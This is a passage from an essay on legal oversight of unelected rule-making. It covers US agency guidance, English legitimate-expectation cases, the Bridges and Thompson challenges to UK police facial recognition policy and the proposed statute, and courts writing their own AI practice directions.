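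When an agency reverses itself, it must still give a fuller explanation if its new position contradicts its earlier findings of fact or if people have relied heavily on the old one. Some statutes also protect people who followed the earlier interpretation in good faith, as the overtime law did for employers. An agency can also promise more consultation than the Act requires, as the FDA does for its most important guidance. *Perez* therefore lets agencies change their positions quickly, whether in response to experience or after an election.

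### When a published policy binds its author

English public bodies can also issue many policies without consulting anyone, but judges may then hold them to what they published. A clear promise or an established policy can create a "legitimate expectation", and a court may quash a decision that goes against it without good reason. In *Mandalia* (2015), the UK Supreme Court applied a related principle, that a public body should follow its own policy unless it has a good reason not to. The Home Office had refused a student's visa application because some bank statements were missing, although its instructions told caseworkers to ask for missing documents first. The court held the refusal unlawful, even though the student had not known about the instructions.

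This principle can affect even national security decisions. In February 2026, the High Court ruled at first instance against the government's ban on the protest group Palestine Action, partly because the home secretary had breached a departmental policy on when to ban an organisation. Parliament had not voted on that policy. Luo and Tan (2026), in *Non-Textual Purposive Limits on Policy*, argue that the judges made errors about what the policy required.

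A public body can still change its policy for the future, so the doctrine protects people from inconsistent treatment much better than from a bad policy. It also makes English and American complaints about guidance sound contradictory, because American critics object that guidance binds too tightly and English judges sometimes object that it doesn't bind tightly enough. The American critics are mostly concerned that guidance binds the public in practice, which lets officials avoid the procedure for making law. The English judges are mostly concerned with whether it binds officials, because binding guidance limits officials' power. *Agency Control and Internally Binding Norms*, a study of three American agencies, similarly argues that guidance can't manage the discretion of agency staff unless some of it binds them.

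### Police facial recognition in Britain

British police forces have used live facial recognition for years under policies they wrote themselves. A camera scans the faces of people walking past, and software compares them with a watchlist of people the police are looking for. An officer decides whether to stop anyone the software matches. The Metropolitan Police, London's main force, first tried the technology at the Notting Hill Carnival in 2016, and South Wales Police began a trial in 2017. No statute dealt specifically with it.

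Edward Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner from Cardiff, challenged the South Wales trial. The central issue was Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life and allows the state to interfere with it only "in accordance with the law". In *R (Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales Police* (2020), the Court of Appeal accepted that this law need not be an Act of Parliament. A police force's own published policy could count if it sufficiently limited what officers could do.

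The South Wales policies failed because they left individual officers too much discretion over whom to look for and where. One watchlist category was wide enough to cover almost anyone, including people who were merely of interest for intelligence purposes, and the policies set no real criteria for choosing locations.

According to Tomlinson (2020), *R (on the application of Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales* was the first successful legal challenge to facial recognition technology. The judges found fault with the police force's assessment of the risks to people's data and with its compliance with the public sector equality duty, which requires public bodies to consider how their decisions affect different groups. The force had not satisfied itself that the software was free of unacceptable racial or sex bias. But Local Government Lawyer's *Use of facial recognition technology was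 unlawful* reports that the court considered the force's use of the technology proportionate.

The judgment set out what the police had to fix and did not require Parliament to act. In March 2022 the College of Policing, which sets professional standards for forces in England and Wales, published national guidance on watchlists and locations. The Metropolitan Police adopted its own revised policy on 11 September 2024.

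That policy allows live facial recognition only in hotspots for crime or missing persons, for protective security operations, and where specific intelligence suggests that a wanted person will be present. According to *The legality of police live facial recognition policy* (Page, 2026), the force finds crime hotspots by dividing London into a grid of hexagons and scoring each one using three years of crime data. Hexagons in the top 25% for their police command area count as hotspots, and the force also draws on its "operational experience". Because the threshold is relative, about a quarter of each area would still qualify if crime halved everywhere.

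Shaun Thompson, a Black community worker, and Silkie Carlo, director of the campaign group Big Brother Watch, challenged the police policy on facial recognition. In February 2024, police had stopped Thompson near London Bridge after the software matched him to an image of his brother. They threatened to arrest him when he refused to give fingerprints. The judges considered only a revised policy, written after that stop. A force can therefore rewrite its policy before a court rules on the version that affected the claimant. This may improve the rules, but it leaves undecided whether the old version was lawful.

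The High Court dismissed the claim in *R (Thompson and Carlo) v Commissioner of Police of the Metropolis* on 21 April 2026. The judges held that the policy sufficiently limited why, where and against whom officers could use the technology. They read "operational experience" as the force's collective, evidence-based knowledge, not one officer's hunch. Every deployment needs senior authorisation and an assessment of whether it is proportionate, including its effect on protest. Administrative Court Blog's *In Accordance With Law* (2026) argues that the judges were wrong to hold that breadth alone cannot make a power unlawful, a central point of law in the case. Page reports that Thompson intends to appeal.

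The ruling is narrow because the claimants challenged only the policy's clarity. The judges therefore did not decide whether using the technology was necessary, and they declined to consider permanent cameras. The claimants raised concerns about racial discrimination but did not bring a claim under the equality duty. The High Court also refused to admit expert reports on how much of London the policy covered and how well the technology worked, because they did not help to decide whether the policy was lawful. Judges in judicial review normally examine a decision's lawfulness and not its merits, so a court can uphold a policy without anyone having shown that it works.

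### From police policy to a statute

Ministers have since decided that published policies are not enough. The Home Office consulted on a new legal framework from 4 December 2025 to 12 February 2026. Liberty, which had supported Bridges, pointed out in *Facial recognition consultation* (2026) that the public was "finally" having its say many years after police first used facial recognition. The Home Office promised in its *Consultation on a new legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2025) to respond within 12 weeks, but ministers took almost nine months.

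The government responded on 4 November 2026 with plans for a statute setting out police powers and duties. The Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) describes the existing law as a "vast patchwork". A new watchdog could ask a court to stop a force from using the technology, and the government would consult the watchdog when writing a statutory code of practice. This resembles the layered approach that Gikay (2026) recommended in *Response to the UK Government's Consultation on New Legal Framework*, with general rules and safeguards in a statute and the details in instruments that ministers can change more easily.

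Professor William Webster, the commissioner who oversees police use of biometrics and surveillance cameras, welcomed the plan but said it lacked important details. In the *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, 2026), he asked which safeguards would go into the statute and which into the code. He had also seen police forces use facial recognition differently, so a person's protection from it may depend on where they live. The promised Police Reform Bill had not reached Parliament when he spoke on 17 November.

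Police use grew while ministers were deciding. The Metropolitan Police tested fixed cameras in Croydon, in south London, from October 2025 to March 2026, a period that included the whole consultation. Three days after Webster's statement, Big Brother Watch (2026) objected that 100 of the force's officers were trying out handheld facial recognition, which officers use to identify a person by scanning their face. The April judgment concerned live facial recognition, so it did not settle whether the rules for the handheld tool are adequate. The group also said that almost a quarter of the people officers in South Wales scanned with such devices were black or Asian, compared with only 7% of the population. That gap needs explaining, though a fair comparison would use the people present where officers were working, who may differ from the area's residents.

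The government defends the technology by its results, crediting the Croydon trial with 173 arrests and saying that crime in the area fell by 10.5% compared with the previous year. The arrests show that the cameras found wanted people. The fall in crime is weaker evidence, because the government's announcement includes no figures for similar areas without cameras. It also omits the number of people officers stopped by mistake, the harm at issue in Thompson's case.

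The police policies improved after *Bridges*, but mainly because a campaigner sued and an independent court found specific faults. According to Panopticon's *AI and Policing*, more than five years then passed before another court examined public-sector use of AI. Official oversight was also weak for part of that time. Biometric Update's *UK tucks biometric bias reports deep into police facial recognition plan* reports that the biometrics commissioner's post was vacant for almost a year before Webster took it up in November 2025.

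### Judges who apply rules they wrote

The judges in *Bridges* reviewed a policy that somebody else had written, whereas when a court issues an AI notice, judges write it, interpret it and decide whom to penalise for ignoring it. The table compares this arrangement with the others.

| Instrument | Who writes it | Must the author consult? | Who can overturn it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binding US agency rule | Agency | Yes, with few exceptions | Courts and Congress |
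| US agency guidance | Agency | Usually not | Courts, and the agency itself |
| English civil procedure rule | Committee of judges, lawyers and others | Yes, whomever it thinks appropriate | Either house of Parliament, and courts |
| English practice direction | Senior judge, usually with a minister's approval | No general duty | Senior judges, and Parliament by statute |
| Police policy on facial recognition | Police force | No general duty | Courts, and the force itself |

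One reason to let judges write these rules is that they see the invented cases and know what a busy courtroom can check. Another is judicial independence. The state is a party to many cases, from prosecutions and tax appeals to claims like Thompson's. If ministers alone decided how people could prepare a case with AI, they would be setting rules for their own opponents. Judges also need some control over procedure to do their job, and a legislature that dislikes a practice direction can override it.

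The objection is that nobody can be a neutral judge of their own rule. Choi, the Canadian litigant who made no AI declaration, lost a motion record under a direction that the same court had issued. A judge applying such a direction may understand it better than anyone, but is unlikely to ask whether the court should have issued it. Judges also have an interest in rules that save them time, such as requiring copies of every authority, which litigants would pay for. Judges hear only from people who file something, so they may never learn that a requirement deterred someone from bringing a case.

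Appeals help with some of this. In *Bovale* (2009), English appeal judges held that a judge could not lay down a general procedure for planning cases that departed from the official rules and directions. But appeal judges come from the same profession, and few litigants will appeal a $100 costs order.

The objection is more or less serious depending on what the direction does. A duty to check that cited cases exist mostly repeats what lawyers already owe the court, so it hardly matters who issued it. New South Wales' original ban on putting subpoenaed documents into even a private AI system went further, because it affected work inside law firms and the software they could usefully buy. No outside body had to approve that ban or the softer rule that replaced it.

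Courts can separate writing guidance from judging cases without giving the writing to ministers. England's Civil Procedure Rule Committee, which is considering the AI recommendations, must include members with experience of lay advice or consumer affairs. Even where a chief justice makes the final decision, a court could ask such a committee to review an AI notice after a year.

### Whether openness can replace a mandate

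Experimentalists have a broader answer to the complaint that nobody voted for these documents. They argue that having to publish reasons and results, and defend them to peers, can hold officials to account better than a vague statute does.

The argument is persuasive as an account of open and reasoned decisions. *Bridges* partly supports it, because the force had to publish its policies for them to count as law, and publication exposed their gaps. But the review that mattered came from judges who could declare the force's conduct unlawful. Courts' AI guidance has had neither that kind of outside review nor much of the reporting that experimentalists want.

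Openness is a less convincing substitute for having a say, because open consultations usually attract insiders. Seifter (2016) describes interest groups as the dominant participants in American agency policymaking. *Why Study Public Participation in Bureaucratic Policymaking* goes further, arguing that influencing national policy takes the resources of organised groups, so ordinary people have a voice mainly through pressure campaigns. A tenant fighting eviction without a lawyer is unlikely to have such a campaign behind them.

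Murphy (2012) writes that American agencies make most of their decisions before they publish a proposed rule, so the comment period mainly creates a record for a later court case. If so, the public loses less influence than the formal rules suggest when an agency issues guidance without comment. It does lose a record that helps people who want to sue.

Peer review among insiders works best for faults that insiders can see. Lawyers in New South Wales could tell the court how its note would disrupt their work, but they had less reason to speak up for litigants in person. The Canadian Bar Association had a fair objection to the Federal Court's short consultation, but a longer one that heard only from lawyers would have had the same limitation. An open invitation can still bring in concerns that the organisers excluded, as England's did with litigants in person.

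A better method is to survey the people affected. For its facial recognition plans, the Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics, facial recognition* (2026) drew on a nationally representative survey of 3,920 adults in England and Wales, and on separate discussions with under-represented groups. A court could do this on a small scale, because its registry has records of who has recently filed without a lawyer. If 400 of them were chosen at random and all answered, the court could estimate to within about five percentage points what share had heard of its AI notice and what share could follow it. Many would not answer, so the uncertainty would be larger, but the court would still learn more about them than from another round of letters from law firms.

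*Co-Governance and the Future of AI Regulation*, a 2025 chapter in the *Harvard Law Review*, proposes that everyone with a stake in AI should help make the rules, not just be consulted on them. The experience it draws on is often local, where the people affected are easier to identify and bring together. A tenants' advice centre could plausibly help write one court's AI notice, but it is harder to say who would represent everyone who walks past a police camera.

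Openness and review are better substitutes for legislation in some cases than in others. A court that asks people to check their citations, consults affected litigants and publishes the results does not obviously need a vote in Parliament. A police force that scans the faces of people it does not suspect is using a coercive power, and most of the public never sees the policy. The force needs a mandate from Parliament as well as a well-written policy, but ten years after the first trial it still has no mandate.
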